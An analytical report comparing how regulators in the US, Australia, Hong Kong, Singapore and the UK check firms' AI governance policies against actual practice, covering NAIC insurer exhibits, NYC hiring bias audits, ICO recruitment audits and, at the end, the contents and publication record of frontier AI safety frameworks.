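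Exhibit C is for high-risk models. The insurer gives each model's version, purpose, builder, risks and limitations, and says whether it can modify the model. It describes how it tests for drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), accuracy and unfair discrimination, among other things, and gives the date of the last test. It also reports any regulatory action over the model, as far as the law permits. But the insurer sets its own criteria for high risk. If our motor insurer rated its photograph model as moderate, the examiner might never receive an Exhibit C for it. Regulators can ask for the insurer's risk assessment, which offers some protection, but an examiner would need to know enough about the model to dispute the rating.

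In Exhibit D, the insurer identifies which of 24 listed types of data its models use, along with any other types. The list includes age, gender, ethnicity or race, criminal convictions, education, income, social media and ZIP code demographics. For each type in use, the insurer explains the purpose and names any outside vendor. These answers can reveal a fairness problem that a policy would not show. For example, the motor insurer may truthfully say that its pricing model does not use race, even though the model uses neighbourhood demographics that correlate closely with race.

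None of the four exhibits requires the insurer to supply its decisions broken down by group. An examiner who completes all four knows which models the insurer uses, what data go into them and how the company says it tests them. To learn whether the premiums are fair, she would have to use her examination powers to request more information.

### The pilot and the industry's objections

Trade groups were already criticising the project heavily when regulators met in Florida in late 2025. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurers were due at the time to take part in a pilot. The pilot began in March 2026 in 12 states: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. It was due to run through September, though regulators expected some states might finish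 later.

Some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a stand-alone questionnaire. Each state could change the questions or add its own. Officials from the 12 states met almost weekly to compare experiences, and they surveyed the participating insurers. These included property and casualty, life, and health insurers.

The states were testing the questionnaire, so the pilot mainly produced a series of redrafts, with no count comparable to ASIC's twelve firms out of 23. Differences between states would also make a combined count hard to interpret, because an insurer answering as part of a formal examination has more reason to be careful than one filling in an ad hoc survey.

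The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the life insurance industry's assets, sent detailed objections in July. It mainly objected that the definition of an AI system could include fixed formulas and traditional scoring methods that regulators already understood. It wanted the definition to exclude generalized linear models and similar transparent models. It also asked the regulators to drop Exhibit D, or at least limit it to high-risk systems, and to let a company send the same answers to several states.

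ACLI supported its case on GLMs by citing an analysis by the European Union's insurance authority. According to ACLI, the analysis found that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the model's structure. This is a good argument against treating GLMs as dangerous in themselves, but a weaker one for excluding them from the Supplement, which mostly covers governance and business practices.

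In version 5.0 the regulators kept GLMs, noting that they too can cause unfair discrimination and need effective governance. But they gave GLMs separate columns in Exhibit A so that an examiner could see when a company relied mostly on them and limit further questions. They dropped two business areas that ACLI had objected to: legal and compliance work, and services for insurance agents. They kept Exhibit D. Regulators "may" accept an earlier submission to another state if it is still current, but the industry wanted a firmer assurance against duplicate requests.

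### Two companies with the same policy

During the pilot, the regulators heard from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength. He told them in Columbus, Ohio, on 13 August that two companies can have the same policy but govern AI very differently in practice.

Suppose two insurers both have the rule "A person reviews every AI-written claims summary before we decide the claim." The reviewer at the first insurer has the original file, time to read it and authority to reject the summary, and she corrects several summaries a week. The reviewer at the second sees only the summary and has a target of 60 an hour. The two companies would get identical results on a checklist.

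Imsirovic named four areas in which a company should be able to show more than a policy. It should have an inventory showing which decisions each system affects and how far the system can act alone. It should be able to say what it did when monitoring found a problem; he regarded a monitoring dashboard that never leads to change as weak evidence. For human oversight, he would look for a case in which somebody challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. The company should also be able to detect a change made by a vendor, test its effect, and stop the system or return to a safe version.

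He also explained how a company's practice can drift from its policy without anyone deciding that it should. A small trial works, more staff start using the tool, and it spreads to new tasks. The company may realise only later that nobody has adapted its procedures to the wider use. Vendors can cause a similar problem by updating a model that the insurer has already approved.

These were one analyst's views, based largely on conversations with insurers, and AM Best had no formal process for collecting data on AI governance. When Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether written procedures were becoming standard, Imsirovic said he had not seen much of this documentation. The answer he heard most consistently was that a human was in the loop. His remarks show why an examiner who is told "a human reviews it" should ask what the human has changed, but they don't show how often practice departs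 from policy.

### Version 7.0 and the November vote

The regulators opened version 6.0 for comment for 14 days, ending on 30 October, and received more than 20 letters. They released version 7.0 in November. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the industry's reaction as generally positive, which is understandable given the regulators' concessions.

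Regulators may now choose to exclude GLMs, rule-based systems and fixed formulas from the Supplement because they already review such models when insurers file their rates. The industry had wanted this exclusion to be automatic. The reasoning is sound for a pricing model that a state examines closely, but less convincing for a statistical model that flags claims for fraud investigation, which the insurer may never have included in a rate filing. Exhibit D now covers only the data used in high-risk models, so an insurer's own risk ratings also determine how much it must disclose about its data.

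The most important change for fairness is the removal of a question, opposed by industry groups, about testing for "proxy relationships". A proxy is a factor that stands in for another, as neighbourhood can stand in for race. An examiner can still notice a suspicious factor in Exhibit D or choose to ask about proxies, but the standard text no longer includes a question about whether the insurer looked for them.

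Other changes made the Supplement more demanding. Version 7.0 adds guidance on human review that is similar to AM Best's advice. Examiners should consider whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and is qualified to judge the tool, and whether evidence such as override rates shows that the review works. They may also ask which changes to a model require new approval or testing, and how an insurer learns of changes or incidents at a vendor.

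The regulators also refused some requests. In version 5.0, an adverse outcome for a consumer was one that violated regulatory standards. Version 7.0's definition of "adverse consumer impact" has no such condition, and insurers worry that it could cover lawful decisions such as a premium increase. The broader definition is more useful for assessing fairness, because an examiner often can't tell whether a decision was lawful before investigating it. The regulators also kept questions about how companies discover staff using AI without approval.

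Throughout the exhibits, examiners ask management questions and request documents that could corroborate the answers. Several commenters proposed formal rules on what evidence should be enough, but the regulators declined to adopt them and referred examiners to the existing handbooks. Examiners in one state could therefore check the same answer more thoroughly than examiners in another.

The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's national meeting in Dallas from 14 to 17 November 2026, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Its adoption remains unconfirmed. A Legal 500 article dated 18 November, the day after the meeting closed, still describes the vote as planned. Adoption would give the states an agreed text, but they would not have to use it because the exhibits are optional.

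### American bank examiners

Bank regulators have produced comparable material. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an organisation of state regulators, released a framework with opening questions, lists of documents to request and step-by-step examination procedures, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). In a January 2026 bulletin described in the same article, Michigan said it expects financial firms to maintain a written AI program. The state encourages even firms that decide against AI to have a policy on acceptable use by employees. A missing policy is therefore easier to criticise in Michigan than it was in ASIC's review.

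The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on generative AI and AI agents. The framework creates no new requirements, and departing from it is not enough by itself to justify a formal supervisory finding, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains. The law firm advises banks that they may need evidence of the human oversight they claim, and that records of approvals and interventions can help.

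### APRA's review of large institutions

In late 2025, APRA examined a selected group of the largest institutions, covering a smaller part of the market than ASIC had but in more depth. It published its findings on 30 April 2026 in a letter to every institution it supervises. APRA did not say how many institutions it examined and gave no counts of policies, so readers have to rely on words such as "most" and "few".

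APRA found that most institutions accepted that existing prudential standards applied to AI, but few had turned this into working governance. They tended to treat AI as just another technology and so missed its particular risks, including bias. Once a model was in use, they had weak controls for monitoring its behaviour, managing changes and retiring it. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management, and APRA thought boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations.

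APRA found that employees were using AI tools outside the approved arrangements, and that in many cases institutions relied mainly on policy instructions or on detecting misuse afterwards. It wanted controls that would prevent unapproved use, such as technical restrictions. A bank that clearly bans entering customer data into an outside chatbot would pass a check of its documents, even if every employee could still open the chatbot at work.

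APRA's criticism of point-in-time and sample-based checks was about the institutions' own assurance. Few of them had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly detect drift, bias or a failing control. Many internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, so their checks often came after the systems were in use. The criticism also applies to regulators' questionnaires. Exhibit C records the date of an insurer's last model test, but a model that passed in March may treat a group of customers differently by September, after a vendor's update or a change in who applies.

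Continuous monitoring doesn't remove the need for occasional deeper checks. A bank that monitors only accuracy will miss a growing gap in refusals between two groups, so somebody has to review what it monitors. APRA also expects comprehensive risk assessments before deployment and throughout a system's life, with monitoring in proportion to how important the use is.

The letter offers limited guidance on fairness and disclosure. APRA mentions bias, and it expects institutions to involve humans in high-risk decisions and consider possible effects on customers. It does not ask institutions to tell customers about AI. Its main concern is whether institutions remain sound and keep operating. The letter adds no new rules, but APRA warned that if institutions fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, it would take stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, pursue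 enforcement.

APRA and ASIC then held nine joint roundtables in June and July 2026, with more than 600 attendees from across the financial system. The regulators held these meetings to share information, not to examine participants' policies. The main themes ASIC reported were about cyber security: fixing software flaws quickly, testing recovery plans, and deciding before a crisis who has authority to act. Fairness and consumer disclosure were not among them. The regulators published an information paper and a checklist for boards, which can help a firm prepare for an attack but don't provide a way to check its credit model for bias.

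### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner checks compliance with a personal data law, so the checks can extend beyond finance. In a round that began in February 2025, the commissioner's office checked 60 organisations from various sectors. It found that 48 used AI in their daily operations, and 24 of those collected or used personal data through AI systems. Of those 24, 19 had a governance structure for AI, such as a committee or a designated person. That is 79% of the 24, or 32% of all 60 organisations. Neither figure is comparable with ASIC's 52%, because an organisation can have an AI committee without a fairness policy, and because the commissioner was checking how organisations handled personal data. The checks covered the notices organisations gave when collecting personal data, but such a notice can comply with privacy law without mentioning AI. The office reported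 no breaches.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, conducted a thematic review like ASIC's but used it to prepare general guidelines. In mid-2024 it examined how selected banks managed the risks of AI models, and in December it published the good practices it had observed. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines for all financial institutions, covering board oversight, AI inventories, assessments of each use's importance, and controls throughout a system's life, including fairness and transparency. These would give later reviewers in Singapore a common text to apply. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk.

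| Review | Who is chosen | What firms provide | Fairness and disclosure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC supplement | Insurers that state examiners select | Counts and inventory of models, AIS Program, details of high-risk models and data | Rules on unfair practices and consumer notification; descriptions of tests | Confidential findings; further examination |
| APRA review, 2025 | Selected large institutions | Not itemised in the letter | Bias as one risk among many; no expectation on disclosure | Letter to the industry; possible enforcement |
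| ASIC–APRA roundtables, 2026 | Attendees from across finance | No policies for examination | Not among the main themes | Information paper and board checklist |
| Hong Kong checks, 2025 | 60 organisations in various sectors | Information on AI use and data handling | Privacy notices | Public report; no breaches found |
| Singapore review, 2024 | Selected banks | Information on AI model risk management | Part of the guidelines proposed afterwards | Good-practice paper, then draft guidelines |

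## Does a firm with a good policy treat people fairly and tell them about AI?

AM Best's warning about companies with identical policies rested mostly on conversations with insurers. The evidence on hiring software is firmer. New York City requires employers to publish statistics on how such software treats different groups, and researchers and state auditors have examined what employers posted. In the UK, inspectors have compared recruitment software suppliers' documents with how their systems worked.

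### What New York employers must publish

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and must repeat the audit every year. The employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on its website and notify candidates that it will use the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must identify the job qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

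The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the number of people in each group who advanced by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the *impact ratio*. An invented employer might publish these figures:

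| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 150 | 72 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |

US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. This employer's lowest ratio is 0.84, so it passes. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and comply with it, though the employer might still face a claim under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

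When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio for both groups is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of those are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview. The impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.33, and the employer does not have to publish it.

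### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices.

These figures may not reflect widespread violations. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that treats a software score as one of three equally weighted criteria meets none of these tests. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. A student who finds no audit on a careers page can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, uses it in a way the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues named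 this "null compliance".

Some employers may have had nothing to post because the law led them to stop using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some did so even though the city was not enforcing the law. A reviewer who counted postings would not distinguish those employers from the ones that ignored the law.

The students could also have missed some documents, because employers put them in different parts of their websites. This is a bigger problem for applicants, who have less time to search. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices. An employer can therefore meet its duty to disclose even if no candidate learns that software scored them.

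Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months, and found 44 audit reports covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit report. According to an earlier industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages does not measure non-compliance either.

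### What the published audits leave out

An employer that has posted an audit has paid an outsider to produce numbers, which is more than any firm had to do to be counted among ASIC's twelve. But readers can often learn little from those numbers about how the employer treats its applicants.

Part of the reason is where the data come from. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit based on little or none of its own hiring. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data. Most reports used real records, but 16% used test data, and in some of these the auditor invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. Such scores have nothing to do with the tool and will usually look fair to every group.

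Missing information about applicants is more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed, and left them out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have had. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* more applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate lies between

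*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the employer in the table above had another 100 applicants whose race it did not know. The selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 28% (84/300) if all 100 were Black and none advanced, or as high as 61% (184/300) if all 100 were Black and all advanced. With the white applicants' rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.56 to 1.23, so the published 0.84 would not show whether the employer passes the four-fifths rule.

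On this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants, whose backgrounds the auditors did not know, had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

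Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is a warning sign. These employers had still complied with the duty to publish. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Much of what Gerchick and colleagues criticised was legal, and only a small part seemed to break the law. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the related point that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules, examine the same tool and report different ratios.

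### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies that posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

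Both sets of reviewers were reading much the same public material. What differed was how they read it. The department had a formal enforcement workbook for investigations and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. It did not use the workbook or consult the office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the Comptroller's 17 items concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. A reviewer who only checks that a company has posted an audit will miss most of these. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which performs such audits itself and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.)

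The department was itself an organisation with a good procedure that its staff did not follow.

The Comptroller's staff counted 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, but one company could account for several, so this doesn't mean that 17 companies broke the law. Nobody has confirmed the violations, because the department declined to investigate them all fully. The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had posted something, so the figures don't cover the many employers that had posted nothing.

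The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if complaints don't reach the department, and 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 hotline never did. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer she was complaining about. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to researching why it received so few complaints or to looking for violations that no one had complained about.

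Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that quiet enforcement doesn't mean low risk, since the department could tighten its reviews quickly. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which an impact ratio published on a website cannot show.

### British inspectors look past the policy

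The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The companies took part voluntarily. Inspectors read their policies, as ASIC had done with financial firms, but also interviewed privacy and technical staff and examined design documents, system specifications and management information. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) records 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

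One company had built a large database of potential candidates from job networking sites and data vendors. It stated in its published privacy information that it kept each profile for one year, but it restarted the year whenever it added new information to a profile, so it was keeping most of the database indefinitely. The statement was specific and easy to check against the law, and an auditor reading it would have had no reason to doubt it. An inspector had to ask how the deletion system worked to find the fault.

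One case study examines bias at a company with the same kind of database. The company had hired an outside organisation to test its search tool for bias, but the tests used only artificial data. The company had also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and other profile information. It let recruiters use these guesses to filter people in or out of the list of suggested candidates, instead of using them to check for bias. A policy promising independent bias testing would have been accurate even though a recruiter could have removed every woman from a shortlist.

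Several other providers did use guessed characteristics to monitor bias, often with the four-fifths rule. They generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough. If the software assigns many people to the wrong ethnic group, the groups' measured rates will move closer together, which can make a real gap look smaller than it is.

The inspectors also looked at what applicants could find out. One company provided a tool that scored written answers to interview questions. Its privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the company's. The contracts did not make clear who was supposed to tell candidates what. The company and the recruiters could each have pointed to a document on disclosure, and a reviewer who read only one of their policies might have assumed that the other covered the details.

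Human review had similar gaps. One company did not check the results of its search tool and relied on recruiters to report poor suggestions, but it had not told them this and gave them no way to do so. Another company's written privacy risk assessment dated from 2019, although the tool had changed significantly since then. Relevant staff there did not fully know which safeguards should be in place.

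Some of these faults could be found without an inspection. Any careful reader would have noticed the unfinished answers in the risk assessment, and several privacy policies barely mentioned AI. Reading a document can reveal what it omits, but is much less likely to reveal that a clear statement, such as the one-year limit, is untrue.

The ICO also reported good practice. Some providers of game-based tests measured bias for each demographic group before launch, and experts compared the groups' scores after each recruitment campaign. The companies had volunteered, so they may have been better run than companies that would have refused. The inspectors' main methods did not include running the tools on candidates, so their findings describe how the companies worked but don't show whether any particular applicant lost a job unfairly.

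The ICO later turned from suppliers to employers, and more than 30 volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many had not fully assessed whether their use of the tools was fair, though a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Many also believed that their recruiters made the decisions and the software only supported them. Where the ICO disagreed, it found that these employers had left out legal safeguards for automated decisions because they did not think they were making any.

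New York employers make the same judgement when they decide whether Local Law 144 covers them. In both places, a legal duty depends on how much weight recruiters give a score in practice. A company can write that "a human makes the final decision" and believe it, while a recruiter with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs rejects everyone below a certain score.

### Why documents and conduct separate

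These companies' documents and conduct could diverge without anyone being dishonest. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders see them as the mark of a proper organisation, whether or not they help with the work. Following those structures closely can get in the way of the work, so organisations let their work drift away from the structures, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It lasts because managers avoid inspecting closely and people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing what the documents describe.

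The firm in ASIC's review whose model register was incomplete fits this account well. Any organisation that gains approval by publishing a document might fit it too, including a frontier AI developer with a safety framework. The theory suggests that the gap between the document and the work will be widest where outsiders reward the document and can't see the work. It does not predict how many firms will have such a gap, and Meyer and Rowan did not measure one.

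Audits can make the problem worse. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls because examining the work itself would be too costly or require expertise they lack. Organisations respond by producing things that auditors can check. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures outsiders but gives them little information about the work. New York's audits of randomly generated scores are an extreme example. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

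Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers created anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed commitment but left managers much of their old discretion. Edelman and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly treated these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. This symbolic compliance goes further than decoupling, because once courts accept the document as compliance, a firm has less reason to close the gap between its policy and its practice.

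A new Connecticut law could test this argument. From October 2027, employers there must notify people when an automated tool is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The law does not require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This could encourage employers to test properly or to buy the cheapest test that will look credible in court, depending largely on whether judges ask what data the tester used.

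### Rules that require a plan

If decoupling were the whole story, there would be little point in making companies write policies. Some evidence from environmental regulation suggests otherwise.

Management-based regulation requires each firm to study its own operations and draw up its own goals and procedures for reducing a risk, whereas governments usually tell firms which methods to use or what result to achieve. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who made the case for this approach in 2003, argued that it suits problems where firms differ too much for a single method to work and where the regulator can't easily measure the result. Both conditions apply to AI fairness. A rule designed for a credit score would not suit a tool that ranks job applicants, and a lender can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. Coglianese and Lazer also recognised the danger that a firm may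 write a plan to satisfy the regulator and then ignore it.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether such plans make a difference. She compared industrial plants in fourteen American states that had required them to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals with plants in states that had not. This helped separate the effect of the planning laws from changes that were happening everywhere. In an invented example, average releases fall from 100 tonnes to 70 in states with a planning law, and from 100 to 85 in states without one. The states with a law would probably have had the same 15-tonne fall without it, so the law's estimated effect is the other 15 tonnes. This holds only if plants in both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

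Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced their releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to cut the amount of toxic waste they produced. The laws did not require them to reduce releases. Some plants evidently found improvements while planning and then made them, so their plans were not purely ceremonial.

A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes and how the programmes worked, and also found strong evidence that they can affect toxic releases. But it points out that plants report this kind of data themselves, and that closer monitoring can push the reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the measured change could therefore be in reporting rather than in pollution.

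The comparison with AI policies has limits. A plant that wastes less of a chemical may buy less of it, so planning can pay for itself. A bias test is more likely to uncover a legal liability, which gives a company a reason not to test thoroughly. Plants and their neighbours could also track a common measure from year to year, the pounds of each chemical released. The nearest equivalent in hiring is the impact ratio, which has the problems described above.

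Anyone who wants to judge a company by its policy faces a further difficulty. Bennear compared plants that were legally required to plan with plants that were not, rather than plants with good plans and plants with bad ones. Her result is a reason for governments to require plans, but it does not show that a reader could tell which of two plants was cleaner by reading their plans.

### When is a policy informative?

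Some policies are still more credible than others, mainly because it is easier to show when a firm has broken them. A specific duty helps most. New York's rules compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, so a correctly calculated impact ratio can't exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors differed on which groups to include in the comparison. They could see this from the published tables, without access to any applications.

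The policy should also name the person or post responsible for each duty. With the circular privacy policies, everyone could assume that telling candidates was somebody else's job. If the policy assigns the notice to the head of recruitment, an auditor knows whom to interview, and the company has to reassign the task when she leaves.

Records need dates, and ideally someone other than the firm should hold a copy. The ICO found risk assessments without dates, and others that companies had completed after they began using the tool or just before the audit. In New York, employers and auditors often posted each year's bias audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. Dated reports that include some bad results and note what the company changed are stronger evidence than a file of only good results.

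The last safeguard is a penalty for false statements, which works only if the company expects to pay it. Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Fines that size could be a serious threat, but the threat is weaker when the enforcer checks 32 companies and finds only one problem. Financial reporting rules go further by holding executives personally responsible. Since 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their company's financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

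Penalties for false statements can also make policies worse by making them vaguer. A lawyer who fears a claim for misleading the public may advise a lender to replace "every quarter" with "as appropriate", which no one can prove untrue. To prevent this, the law has to specify what the company must say. Connecticut's law will do so for notices, which must give the tool's trade name and purpose, the categories and sources of personal data it uses, and contact details for the organisation using it. A false statement about any of these would be easy to recognise.

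## Can a policy checklist be applied to frontier AI safety frameworks?

A frontier safety framework is also a policy that a company writes for itself, so a reviewer could apply ASIC's questions to it unchanged and get clear answers. But some of those answers would mean something quite different than they would for a bank, and the reviewer would miss most of what the frameworks are meant to do.

### What the frameworks contain

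In a frontier safety framework, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without extra protection, and promises to add that protection or stop if a model acquires one of them (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). A typical framework therefore has risk domains (the kinds of catastrophe it covers), capability thresholds within each domain, safeguards for each threshold, and rules on who decides.

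The table compares these parts of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | CBRN; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | CBRN; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
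| One threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Safeguard | Filters on the model's use, access controls and security at least as strong as today's | No release unless safeguards bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Very strong security against theft of the model |
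| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; a separate document has more detail | "The appropriate governance function" |

The safeguards in the table are not equally binding. Google DeepMind only recommends its highest security level, and says the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic separates its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. All three companies would still pass a checklist item for "safeguards tied to thresholds".

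### Who has published a framework?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, the British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which 16 companies made at a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, IBM, Samsung and Mistral AI among the signatories. The 16 companies agreed to assess severe risks, define the thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google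 DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

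About ten months after the deadline, 60% of the signatories had kept their promise to publish, or 70% if IBM and Samsung count. A company missing from METR's list may still have a framework, since it could have given one to a regulator privately. The students who searched New York employers' websites for bias audits had the same difficulty. The list also starts from the companies that signed. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models Pistillo describes as reportedly comparable to some of OpenAI's, appears in neither group.

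### Fairness, and whom the company must tell

Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) and OpenAI's framework (published 28 May 2026) do not mention fairness or bias. Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) does not list fairness as a risk domain.

ASIC's loose test for a "reference" would make scoring inconsistent here too. Anthropic says that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. Google DeepMind refers readers to Google's AI Principles and wider responsibility practices. A generous reviewer might follow these references and credit both companies for fairness, while a strict reviewer would credit neither.

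Two other developers would pass even the strict test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at-scale" among its potential risks, and that Cohere covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. On that basis, two of the twelve published frameworks (17%) address fairness, compared with 52% of the firms in ASIC's review.

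This does not show that AI developers neglect bias more than Australian financial firms do. The firms in ASIC's review had written general policies on their use of AI, whereas most frontier frameworks cover only catastrophes. OpenAI's covers risks of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Suppose lenders use a biased model and wrongly refuse $10,000 loans to 100,000 reliable borrowers. That is $1 billion of lending, but it is spread over 100,000 separate decisions, and few people would call it a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which are even less like a refused loan.

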